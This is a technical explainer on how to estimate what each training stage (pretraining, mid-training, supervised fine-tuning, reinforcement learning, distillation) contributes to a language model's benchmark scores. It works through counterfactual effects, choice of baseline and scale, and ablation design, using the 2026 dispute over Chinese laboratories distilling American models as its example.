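# How to measure what each training stage contributes to a language model's capability

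## The stages of training and the dispute over what each one contributes

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next in a text. A program generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from those probabilities and adding it to the end. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training the model in stages. A stage is a part of training with its own data and its own objective, which is the quantity that training pushes up. It must also be possible to say what removing or replacing that part would mean.

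Measuring a training stage's contribution means estimating how much of the finished model's capability came from that stage. Capability usually means a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Developers want these estimates, and governments became interested in them during 2026, when American companies and agencies accused Chinese laboratories of building competitive models partly by training them on answers from American models. That dispute depends on how much those answers contributed to the Chinese models' capability, and good estimates of this are scarce.

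### One pipeline in order

Leading companies keep most of their recipes private, so open projects give the clearest view of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights. The team published its data mixtures and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every major stage.

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage by volume of data. Instella-MoE's pretraining corpus ran to 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. The model learns to predict the next token, an objective that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes as

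$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a passage from the corpus, x_t is its t-th token and x_{<t} is everything before that token. Where the model gave the true next token a low probability, training adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal of fact, grammar and code but only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from later-stage training, calls this "knowledge without behavior".

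Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller corpus rich in mathematics, code and written-out reasoning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) treats the stage as preparation for reinforcement learning. Instella-MoE's mid-training corpus was about 100 billion tokens, roughly a seventieth of its pretraining corpus, and the model's average across twelve benchmarks rose from 77.8 to 80.9. The team then trained on about 214 billion further tokens to increase the amount of text the model can take in at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000. That step also used next-token prediction, so an analyst could reasonably count it as part of mid-training or as a separate stage.

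Everything after the base model goes by the name of post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The data are now example prompts paired with good answers. The formula hardly changes:

$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) + \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) + \dots + \log P_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})\right]$$

The sum covers only the tokens of the answer y, given the prompt x, so the model learns to respond to a prompt instead of extending it. Instella-MoE used about 2.9 million examples, many with the reasoning written out before the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, used 9 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, and its developers describe supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as setting the baseline that reinforcement learning builds on.

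Reinforcement learning (RL) supplies no answers to imitate. The model writes its own attempts at a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In symbols, the objective is the expected score

$$J_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The important change is that y, under the expectation sign, now comes from the model itself instead of a data set. Liu and colleagues sampled eight attempts per prompt and compared each score with the average of the eight. If two attempts score 10 and six score 0, the average is 2.5, so training makes the two good attempts more likely, with a weight of 7.5 each, and the others less likely, with a weight of 2.5 each. If all eight score the same, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so RL can't improve a model that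 never succeeds.

Instella-MoE's RL used only 29,800 prompts, but it ran for 1,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 700,000 attempts. Generating attempts takes most of the computing in RL, so comparing the prompt count with pretraining's trillions of tokens makes RL look smaller than it was. The RL stage trained only one skill, following explicit instructions such as a word limit. *Rufus-Air*, by contrast, has seven stages after SFT, beginning with RL on reasoning, on coding and on instruction-following.

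The sequence of stages also varies. Liu and colleagues inserted direct preference optimization (DPO) between SFT and RL. DPO uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows models through post-training, including Apertus 1.5, which went through RL before DPO, and a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to RL, without SFT.

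### Where another model's output comes in

Teacher data is text that one model, the teacher, generates and developers use to train another model, the student. Developers can use it at nearly every point in the training pipeline.

In pretraining, developers have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner prose or into questions and answers, so the wording is the model's but the facts come from people. In mid-training, they add synthetic problems and solutions. One 37-billion-token Instella-MoE mixture included 3.9 billion tokens of synthetic mathematics. The DPO pairs were also teacher data, each comparing a reasoning trace from Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), with one from a much smaller model in the same family.

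Practitioners think distillation has most of its effect during SFT, when the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers to prompts, including its reasoning if the developer can get it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the company Zyphra, describes such data as mostly cold-start material for mid-training and SFT, with larger gains coming later from RL. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, takes a similar view in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. He also says some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, because imitation picks up the teacher's stock phrases along with its skills. Such a slip is decent evidence that the training data included a teacher's text, but it doesn't show how much that text helped.

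In RL, a teacher model can grade the student's attempts against a rubric, so the student gets scores but no text to copy.

All of this now goes under the name "distillation", which used to mean something narrower. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced knowledge distillation in 2015 as a way to match a teacher's output probabilities. At each position in a text the student minimises

$$-\sum_{v} P_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\log P_\theta(v)$$

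where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Instella-MoE's vocabulary has 128,896 tokens, so a student trained this way would have 128,896 target numbers at each position, including how likely the teacher thought the near misses were. Someone who has only the teacher's text sees one token y at that position and minimises −log P_θ(y). The two are related, since averaging the second expression over many tokens drawn from the teacher gives the first. Text is a noisy sample of what the probabilities would have shown directly.

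The distinction matters in practice because companies sell access to their best models through an interface that returns text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that this makes distillation in the strict sense impossible, and that "synthetic data" would be a better general name for what happens today. A later Interconnects post, *The distillation panic*, objects to the word "distillation" on other grounds, because developers everywhere distill routinely, while the Chinese laboratories are accused of abusing access.

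On-policy distillation sits closer to the 2015 idea. The student writes an answer, and the teacher, without writing anything, reports how probable it would have found each token. Liu and colleagues give each token the signal

$$A_t = \log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

and train on it with the same machinery as RL. If the teacher would have given a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gave it 0.1, the signal is log 5, about 1.6, and training makes that token more likely. This requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student chose, so in general a laboratory can do it only with a model whose weights it holds. In Instella-MoE's case both teachers were earlier versions of the model itself, one specialised in following instructions and one not, and no ability came in from outside at that step. An analyst who counted every use of "distillation" in a technical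 report as borrowing from a rival would go badly wrong.

Commentators disagree about whether distillers also obtain a closed model's hidden reasoning. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, finds no evidence that they get full private reasoning chains. Lambert holds that SFT on a rival model's answers depends on getting it to reveal its reasoning tokens, because the data would be very hard to train on without them.

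### Why the finished model does not show its stages

Each training stage updates the same weights, starting where the previous stage stopped. If training starts at θ₀ and stage k changes the weights by Δ_k, then the final weights are exactly θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_n. This sum doesn't show how much each stage contributed to the model's capability, for two reasons. First, the size and direction of each change depend on the weights left by earlier stages, so the same SFT data would have changed a different base model differently. Second, the model's score is not a sum over its weights, so a change that has no effect alone may change the score a lot when it follows another.

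Checkpoints help measure what each training stage contributes, though less than one might hope. Instella-MoE's scores on GSM8K (school-level math word problems) and HumanEval+ (short programming tasks) were as follows.

| Checkpoint | GSM8K | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 70.9 | 56.0 |
| After mid-training | 77.1 | 59.9 |
| After long-text training | 62.8 | 55.0 |
| After a further 20 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code | 81.5 | 65.7 |

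The last step raised the GSM8K score by 18.7 points, three times the gain from mid-training, with a fifth of the tokens. Most of that rise recovered a loss from the long-text step just before it. Measured from the end of mid-training, the gain is about 4 points. Both figures are calculated correctly, and which one counts as the last step's contribution depends on whether the long-text step would have happened anyway.

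Comparing checkpoints can also credit a gain to the wrong stage. *What Broke & Why* describes a model whose attempts were at first not worth grading, so RL had nothing to reinforce. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and some failed, and RL could begin. A checkpoint comparison would attribute the later gains to RL, although they might not have happened without the SFT.

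Some recipes split training into several variants and later merge them, so there is no single sequence of checkpoints to follow. Liu and colleagues trained three variants in mid-training and averaged their weights. The makers of OLMo 2, another open model, did much the same for its two larger versions, so *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) had to use one variant's checkpoints to represent the whole stage. Outsiders have no access to a closed model's checkpoints.

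### Who wants to know

*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of learning to study how best to divide a fixed amount of computing among pretraining, SFT and RL. In that model, a longer round of SFT lowers the error that RL finally reaches, with diminishing returns. After a short round, the remaining error depends strongly on how good pretraining was. The best split therefore cannot be found one stage at a time. The choice has become more pressing because improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report*. To make it, a developer needs to know how much additional computing in each stage would improve the model, and knowing how much each stage contributed to past gains is less useful.

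Governments want to know whether cutting a rival off from its teacher, the model whose outputs it trains on, would slow it down. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists training on competitors' outputs among the ways a lab short of compute can catch up, but adds that such methods change the race only if they help these labs much more than labs with plenty of compute. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that Chinese developers moved to Google's models once Anthropic and OpenAI tightened access. The relevant comparison for policy is therefore between one teacher and the next best available. The gap between those two may be much smaller than the gap between having a teacher and having none.

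Auditors ask a third kind of question, about responsibility. A bias in a finished model may have come from the web corpus, the mid-training mixture or post-training, and different people chose each. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* tested OLMo 2 checkpoints from all three phases for this reason. If a stage used data from a teacher model, the bias may have come from another company's model.

The current dispute began on 23 February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic, which favours export controls on advanced chips, wrote that these laboratories' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its evidence covered the volume of exchanges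 and the skills targeted, but it did not estimate the resulting gain in capability. Lambert, in Interconnects, doubted that distillation was a crucial factor. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI made a much stronger claim than Anthropic's in a joint advisory, which called distillation the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy. Epoch AI had estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. In July, Sokhansanj argued that too little was known about how much distillation contributes, and proposed that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026, treats distillation as a serious threat but acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate the Chinese laboratories' own progress from gains made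 through distillation.

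## Fixing the quantity before measuring it

How much a model gained from distillation depends on what it is compared with. In the current dispute, Anthropic's claim that distillation helped Chinese laboratories stay close to the American frontier implies a comparison with the same laboratories doing no distillation. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) wrote that distillers make "faster and larger capability gains than they would independently". Faster gains are measured in months and larger gains in test scores, and a laboratory could get a lot of one and little of the other.

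### Five quantities

Statisticians handle such questions with potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result if some treatment happens, Y(0) is the result if it doesn't, and the treatment's effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of these results happens, so the other must come from an experiment or an estimate. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies this to training. Y measures the finished model's behaviour, the treatment is one stage's weight updates, and Y(0) is the behaviour of a model that skipped those updates and went through all the others.

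For distillation, let Y(d, r) be a model's score, where d is 1 if the developer trains on the teacher's answers, 0 if nothing takes their place, and a if the developer uses the next best source of data at the same cost. The variable r is 1 if the developer also runs the other later stages, such as RL, and 0 if not. Suppose Y(0,0) = 40, Y(1,0) = 55, Y(0,1) = 60, Y(a,1) = 77 and Y(1,1) = 80. Let T(d) be the number of months the developer needs to reach a score of 80, and suppose T(1) = 12 and T(0) = 15.

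| Quantity | Formula | In the example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 20 points | An auditor tracing a trait of a finished model, or a developer thinking of dropping a stage |
| Addition effect | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 15 points | A developer with a base model and money for one more stage |
| Replacement effect | Y(1,1) − Y(a,1) | 3 points | A government or company thinking of cutting off one teacher |
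| Share of the total gain | Removal effect ÷ (Y(1,1) − Y(0,0)) | 50% | Anyone handing out credit |
| Time saved | T(0) − T(1) | 3 months | Anyone planning around a lead |

Someone who put the addition effect on top of the share formula would get 37.5% instead of 50%, from the same five scores.

The replacement effect is the right measure of what a developer loses when it is cut off from a teacher. The developer in the example would switch to the substitute and lose 3 points, rather than the 20 points of the removal effect. The substitute might be another American model, as in the turn to Gemini that The Information reported, or human experts, whom a Chinese laboratory can hire at home. It might also be a Chinese model that has already acquired the first teacher's skills. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has extracted these gains, others can freely distill from its models. A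 cut-off after that point has an even smaller effect.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, has the closest thing to a published replacement effect in its supplement. The team trained two copies of Qwen's base model with 32 billion weights. One learned by SFT from 800,000 samples generated with R1, and the other went through more than 10,000 steps of RL with no teacher. On AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, the distilled copy scored 72.6% and the RL copy 47.0%. The two methods used very different amounts of resources, and neither copy went on to a further round of RL, which might have narrowed the 25.6-point gap. The comparison also replaces R1 with no teacher instead of the next best one.

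Time saved is hard to determine because it depends on how the laboratory would otherwise have progressed. ByteDance is the closest real example of such an alternative history. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. How much slower is unknown, and it can't be inferred from ByteDance's position today because the company differs from its rivals in many other ways.

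### Choosing the baseline

A training stage's share of the total gain depends on the starting point used to measure it. For example, DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying RL to its base model without SFT, and the AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

With random weights as the baseline, the starting score is practically zero, so pretraining accounts for 15.6 of 77.9 points, or 20%, and RL for the other 80%. With the raw pretrained model as the baseline, RL accounts for all of the gain by construction. With the previous model, DeepSeek-V3 (released in December 2024), as the baseline, the whole project gained about 41 points, from V3's 39.2% to R1's 79.8%.

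A baseline of random weights suits the question of where a capability came from, but the stages' shares of the gain over that baseline needn't add up to 100%. Without pretraining, RL would have nothing correct to reinforce and the score would stay near zero, so removing pretraining eliminates 100% of the gain, while removing RL eliminates 80%. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek report a milder form of RL's dependence on pretraining. RL consistently failed to produce meaningful improvement on AIME with base models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, and it began to work only when they moved to larger ones.

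The previous model is the natural baseline for a developer who wants to know what the latest round of work added. It can mislead someone studying distillation, because if the previous model also learned from a teacher, the baseline already includes the effect of that earlier teacher data and the comparison measures only the latest round's contribution.

### What stays fixed

Removing a stage frees its budget, and the analyst has to decide what happens to that budget. Suppose a developer spent a million dollars on a teacher model's answers. At $4.50 per million output tokens, the price that CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, lists for GPT-5.4 mini, this buys about 220 billion tokens. The same money buys 10,000 hours from experts at $100 an hour, or 10 million words if each writes 1,000 words an hour. Holding tokens fixed would mean comparing 220 billion teacher tokens with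 220 billion expert tokens, which nobody could afford. Holding money fixed means comparing 220 billion teacher tokens with 10 million expert words, which is the comparison the developer faces. Holding compute fixed means spending the freed compute on something else, such as more RL. As Epoch AI also notes, savings in tokens, money and compute don't convert easily into one another.

Experimenters often change more than one of these at once without meaning to. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which is open about this problem, compares small models trained on labels from three teachers. Two of the teachers have 8 billion weights each and differ only in whether they reason before they answer, so a difference between their students points to the effect of reasoning. The difference appeared on the open-ended part of the task and hardly at all on classification, where the students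 scored 57.8 and 55.3. The third teacher was a much larger model inside a commercial pipeline that also added synthetic data, and the paper calls that comparison "a systems comparison, not a clean control". Most comparisons between companies' models are also systems comparisons.

The later stages need a decision as well. In the definition that Zhang and colleagues use, the counterfactual model skips one stage and then goes through the later updates with the same data and the same learning rates. A real developer who lost a stage would adjust. Without SFT, for example, the team might run RL for longer. Write R for the recipe the developer actually used in the later stages and R′ for any recipe it could have used. Then

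$$Y(1,R) - \max_{R'} Y(0,R') \;\le\; Y(1,R) - Y(0,R)$$

since R is itself one of the options on the left. Retuning can therefore only shrink the measured effect of the missing stage. The version without retuning suits an auditor, who wants to know what a stage did to this particular model. A developer planning the next model, or a government guessing how a rival will respond, needs the version with retuning.

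### The scale can reverse the ranking

Suppose a model scores 50% on a benchmark before two stages of training, 80% after stage one and 95% after stage two. In percentage points, stage one added 30 and stage two added 15, a split of 67/33. The other common scale is log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The three scores become 0, 1.39 and 2.94. Stage one now adds 1.39 and stage two adds 1.56, a 47/53 split, so stage two contributes more.

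Both splits are right. Percentage points count how many more of these problems the model solves, which is what a user with exactly these problems would care about. The case for log-odds comes from a standard model of test-taking, item response theory, which CAISI uses to compare AI models. It gives each model i an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

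Taking log-odds of both sides gives θ − δ. When training raises θ, the log-odds on every task rise by the same amount, however hard the task is, but the rise in percentage points depends on where the model started. CAISI's published scale measures the same quantity in different units, with 200 points for every tripling of the odds. On that scale, stage one adds about 252 points and stage two about 284.

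Log-odds are hard to use for scores near 0% or 100%. A score of 100% has no finite log-odds, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. Near the top, luck can also change the log-odds a lot. On a 30-question exam, going from 28 correct answers to 29 roughly doubles the odds, from 14 to 29, while going from 15 to 16 raises them by only a seventh. An analyst working with scores above 90% should probably find a harder benchmark before debating which scale to use.

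Compute-equivalent gain tries to escape the problem by converting every improvement into training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced it to compare improvements that developers make after initial training, such as better prompts and the use of tools. If Y₀(C) is the score of a model trained with compute C and no enhancement, and Y₁(C) the score with it, the gain is the number g for which

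$$Y_0(g\,C) = Y_1(C)$$

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" found that most of the enhancements it surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. It relies on published results and includes no new experiments. These gains multiply, so a stage worth 5× followed by one worth 4× gives 20×, and dividing the total into shares requires logarithms. The gains also depend on how steeply scores rise with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 1 to the log-odds, stage one in the example would be worth 24× and stage two 36×. On a benchmark where extra pretraining barely helps, a modest rise in score gives a very large g, or g may not exist because no amount of pretraining would reach the new score. Epoch AI found very different gains from distillation on two benchmarks for the same models.

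Governments tend to prefer a gap in months, which is easy to understand but also easy to misuse. The size of the gap can depend more on the choice of benchmarks than on the models' capability. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it put the model about 8 months behind the American frontier on a suite that it had committed to in advance, but about 2 months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found a similar spread for Moonshot's Kimi K3. The analyst put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agent and coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, which uses item response theory.

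Those figures count back to the date when the frontier had the same score. scaling01's trend lines instead projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release. Neither gap measures time saved, because a gap compares a laboratory with its rivals. A laboratory could save six months through distillation while the gap stayed constant because its rivals had also sped up.

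### One attempt or many

Benchmarks for reasoning usually report pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, and N is the number of problems, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

If a base model solves a problem 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@64 is already 96%. RL that raises the chance of success to 80% therefore adds 75 points of pass@1 and less than 4 points of pass@64. Measuring pass@k gives pretraining credit for putting the solution within reach, while measuring pass@1 gives RL credit for making it reliable. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the researcher Kambhampati says that if the right answer is among the base model's top 15 guesses, RL can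 make it the top guess.

On AIME 2024, R1 had a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0%. If every problem had the same 79.8% chance of success, 64 attempts would have solved all of them. Instead, R1 failed to solve three of the exam's thirty problems in any of its 64 attempts. Further training that only made existing successes more reliable would not help with those three.

Majority voting, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one, can change a comparison just as much. Guo and colleagues distilled R1 into Qwen models of several sizes. On a single attempt, the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% and the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%. With majority voting over 64 answers, both scored 83.3%. The larger base model's measured contribution therefore falls from 17.1 points to zero when the sampling method changes.

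### Equal test conditions

The tools and computing a model may use to answer affect its score, so they have to match when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The prompt also affects the score, but it is usually better to tune it equally hard for each model than to give both the same one. DeepSeek found that worked examples in the prompt consistently made R1 worse, although they are a common way to test base models. Giving R1 and its base model the same examples would therefore understate what post-training did.

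An agent's score also depends on its scaffolding, the program that supplies its tools and feeds the results back to the model. CAISI gave every model the same scaffolding and token budget, with a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. Its scores there tend to be lower than other evaluators', and CAISI thinks differences in prompts, scaffolding and budgets are the likely reason. Subtracting one evaluator's score for an old model from another's score for a new one therefore mixes the effects of training and test conditions. Davidson and colleagues found such large gains from prompts and tools alone that the error could easily be bigger than the effect of a whole training stage.

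The inference budget, meaning the computing spent on producing an answer, is harder to set because RL partly teaches a model to use more of it. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Cutting R1 off at 711 tokens would remove much of what RL taught it. Giving both models the same generous limit is fairer, but it credits RL with a gain that users pay for on every question. Where the money matters, it helps to measure scores at several limits and compare models at equal cost per problem.

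### Which capability

Even for one model under one set of test conditions, a training stage has a separate effect on each benchmark. After a short first round of SFT, R1 went through three more training stages, and Guo and colleagues published scores for the checkpoint after each of the three. The benchmarks included AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, Aider-Polyglot, which tests code editing, and SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

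| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Aider-Polyglot | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First RL | +15.0 | +5.7 | +18.9 | +10.4 |
| Second SFT | +4.1 | +6.3 | +19.2 | −3.3 |
| Second RL | +1.7 | +25.5 | +8.5 | +5.2 |

The first round of RL contributed most to mathematics, and the second contributed most to the judge's scores. SFT, which came between them, made factual recall worse. Averaging the four columns would give each stage a single number, but the analyst would have to choose the weights, and different weights would change the order of the stages.

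### Where teacher data begins

All of these formulas assume that a developer either used teacher data or didn't. That is harder to determine when a model is trained on web text, because people have been posting chatbots' answers online for years. In the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in *Nature*, Guo and colleagues state that they pretrained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on plain web pages and e-books and deliberately added no synthetic data. They also say that some of those pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so the model may have picked up knowledge from other models indirectly. They don't say how many pages did or how much this affected the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that DeepSeek told the paper's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning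 examples from OpenAI's models.

Outsiders can't check either statement against the data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company zero on disclosure of how it acquired its data, partly because DeepSeek didn't make clear where all the data for the step from V3 to R1 came from. DeepSeek did run one relevant control, repeating its RL method on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model from August 2024, a month before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The gain can't have come from o1's reasoning leaking onto the web, but it could have come partly from answers written by earlier models such as GPT-4, if those were in the base model's data.

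The measured effect of buying answers through an interface excludes whatever the laboratory already got from American models' output on the web, so it understates how much the laboratory has gained from those models in total. It is still the right figure for a government considering whether to close accounts, because the web pages will stay up either way.

Data that a model has filtered or rephrased needs a description of exactly what the model did. If the model only chose which pages to keep, the text is still human-written and the model contributed only the selection, so the fair comparison is with the same crawl passed through a simpler filter. If the model rewrote the pages, the fair comparison is with the original pages at the same number of tokens.

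In self-distillation the teacher is an earlier copy of the student, as it was for Instella-MoE. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher is a frozen copy of the model that also sees a solution chosen by agreement among the model's own attempts. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities without seeing the solution. It gained 10.5 points, while ordinary SFT on the same solutions gained 1.4. Replacing the solution with an empty placeholder left the model almost unchanged, so the gain depended on the solution. Because the solution came from the model's own attempts, training taught the model to do in one attempt what it could already do by voting. This is a real effect of the stage on pass@1, and none of it came from another laboratory's model.

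## Ablation: retraining with a stage removed, added or swapped

Every effect in the previous section compares the finished model with one that its developer never trained. In an ablation, the analyst trains that missing model by repeating the training run with one stage removed, added or swapped for another, then tests both models under the same conditions and subtracts one score from the other. Experimenters call each version of the training run an arm, as in a clinical trial.

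In an invented example, a model has finished general pretraining, and its developer can add up to three more stages: curated web data (W), teacher data (T) and reinforcement learning (R), always in that order. Training every combination gives eight scores, which form a combination table.

| Stages added | none | W | T | R | W+T | W+R | T+R | W+T+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 30 | 45 | 22 | 50 | 50 | 65 | 70 |

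The full recipe gains 50 points over the baseline. There are at least three ways to credit the stages for that gain.

| Stage | Added alone to the baseline | Removed from the full recipe | Checkpoint after minus checkpoint before |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| T | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| R | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Sum | 37 | 45 | 50 |

The last column compares checkpoints saved during a single training run, which scored 20, 30, 50 and 70. This needs no retraining, and the entries always add up to the total gain because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. But it isn't an ablation, because it credits each stage given the stages before it and ignores those after it. W gets 10 points because it ran before T, but leaving W out of the full recipe lowers the score by only 5, since T makes up the other 5. If the developer had run T before W, the column would show 5 for W and 25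 for T. The checkpoint difference is guaranteed to equal the removal effect only for the last stage, since no stage follows it.

### Running the arms

Which models to compare depends on the decision. To decide whether to drop a stage, you need a model trained with the full recipe and one trained without that stage. To decide which stage to add next, you need the current model with and without the candidate stage. To decide whether to replace a stage, you need a model trained with the original stage and one trained with the substitute.

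The cost of an ablation depends mostly on how early the change comes, because every later stage must be rerun from different weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives unusually full figures for the Allen Institute for AI's open models. The model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days to train on 1,024 GPUs, or $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. General pretraining took about 44.5 of those days, mid-training 1.5, the step for longer texts about one and post-training nine. Removing the final stage requires no further training, since the checkpoint before it already exists. Removing mid-training means repeating about ten days of work, at a cost of up to half a million dollars, and changing the pretraining data means repeating the whole run.

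The analyst then equalises the compute budgets. If the compute freed by dropping T goes unused, the measured effect of T includes the effect of extra compute. If another stage gets it, the experiment replaces T with more training in that stage instead of only removing T. An analyst with enough compute should run both versions.

Each arm also needs an equal tuning budget. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates for SFT, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and explains that it must search for the best settings "for a given base model". Settings tuned for the full recipe will therefore tend to handicap an arm with a different base model. Unequal tuning also creates spurious effects. If identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten will score about 3 points above the average. A developer who runs the full recipe ten times, keeps the best score, and runs the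 ablated recipe once will therefore measure a contribution of about 3 points from a stage that contributes nothing.

An auditor may have good reason not to retune. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows treated and control versions of OLMo 2. Its DPO run used the original developers' logged configuration, including the 2,905 steps, and changed only the starting model and details such as file paths. The paper also reports that one RL stage ran on GPUs with more memory than the others. Scoring the same endpoints twice gave identical results, so randomness in the scoring could not explain a difference between the two versions.

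Chance in training is harder to exclude. A random seed fixes such things as the order of the data and the attempts that a model samples during RL, and a different seed gives a somewhat different model. If σ is the standard deviation between seeds, and an effect combines m scores that each average k runs, its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

With σ = 2, the removal effect of W is a difference between two scores, so one run per arm gives 5 points with a standard error of 2.8. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 10.5, so the analyst can't rule out that W had no effect. Four runs per arm narrow the interval to about 2 to 8. Public recipes rarely use that many runs. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the institute's previous models, tried five learning rates for SFT and repeated only the best one with a second seed.

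The benchmark also adds noise. A model that solves half of a 30-question exam has a standard error of about 9 percentage points because the exam is so short. Testing all arms on the same questions cancels part of this noise, and using a longer benchmark reduces it more.

### Substitutes and complements

The sums in the table of effects miss 50 because the stages affect each other. For two stages, the interaction effect is the joint gain minus the two separate gains. Writing v for the score and ∅ for the baseline,

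$$I(A,B) = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

In the example this gives

- I(W,T) = 50 − 30 − 45 + 20 = −5
- I(W,R) = 50 − 30 − 22 + 20 = +18
- I(T,R) = 65 − 45 − 22 + 20 = +18

W and T are substitutes. They teach some of the same things, so together they add less than the sum of their separate gains. R complements both. It adds 20 points after W or T but only 2 on the baseline, presumably because the baseline model so rarely succeeds that there is little to reinforce.

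There is also a three-way term, which corrects for what the pairs get wrong:

$$I(W,T,R) = 70 - 50 - 50 - 65 + 30 + 45 + 22 - 20 = -18$$

The three-way term measures how much the interaction between two stages changes when the third is present. Without T, W and R reinforce each other by 18 points. With T, their interaction is 70 − 50 − 65 + 45 = 0. RL needed a model that sometimes succeeds, and either data source could supply one, so having both helps RL no more than having one. Counting +18 for each source's pairing with RL therefore counts the same benefit twice, and the −18 corrects for this. The separate gains (37), the pairs (31) and the three-way term (−18) add up to 50.

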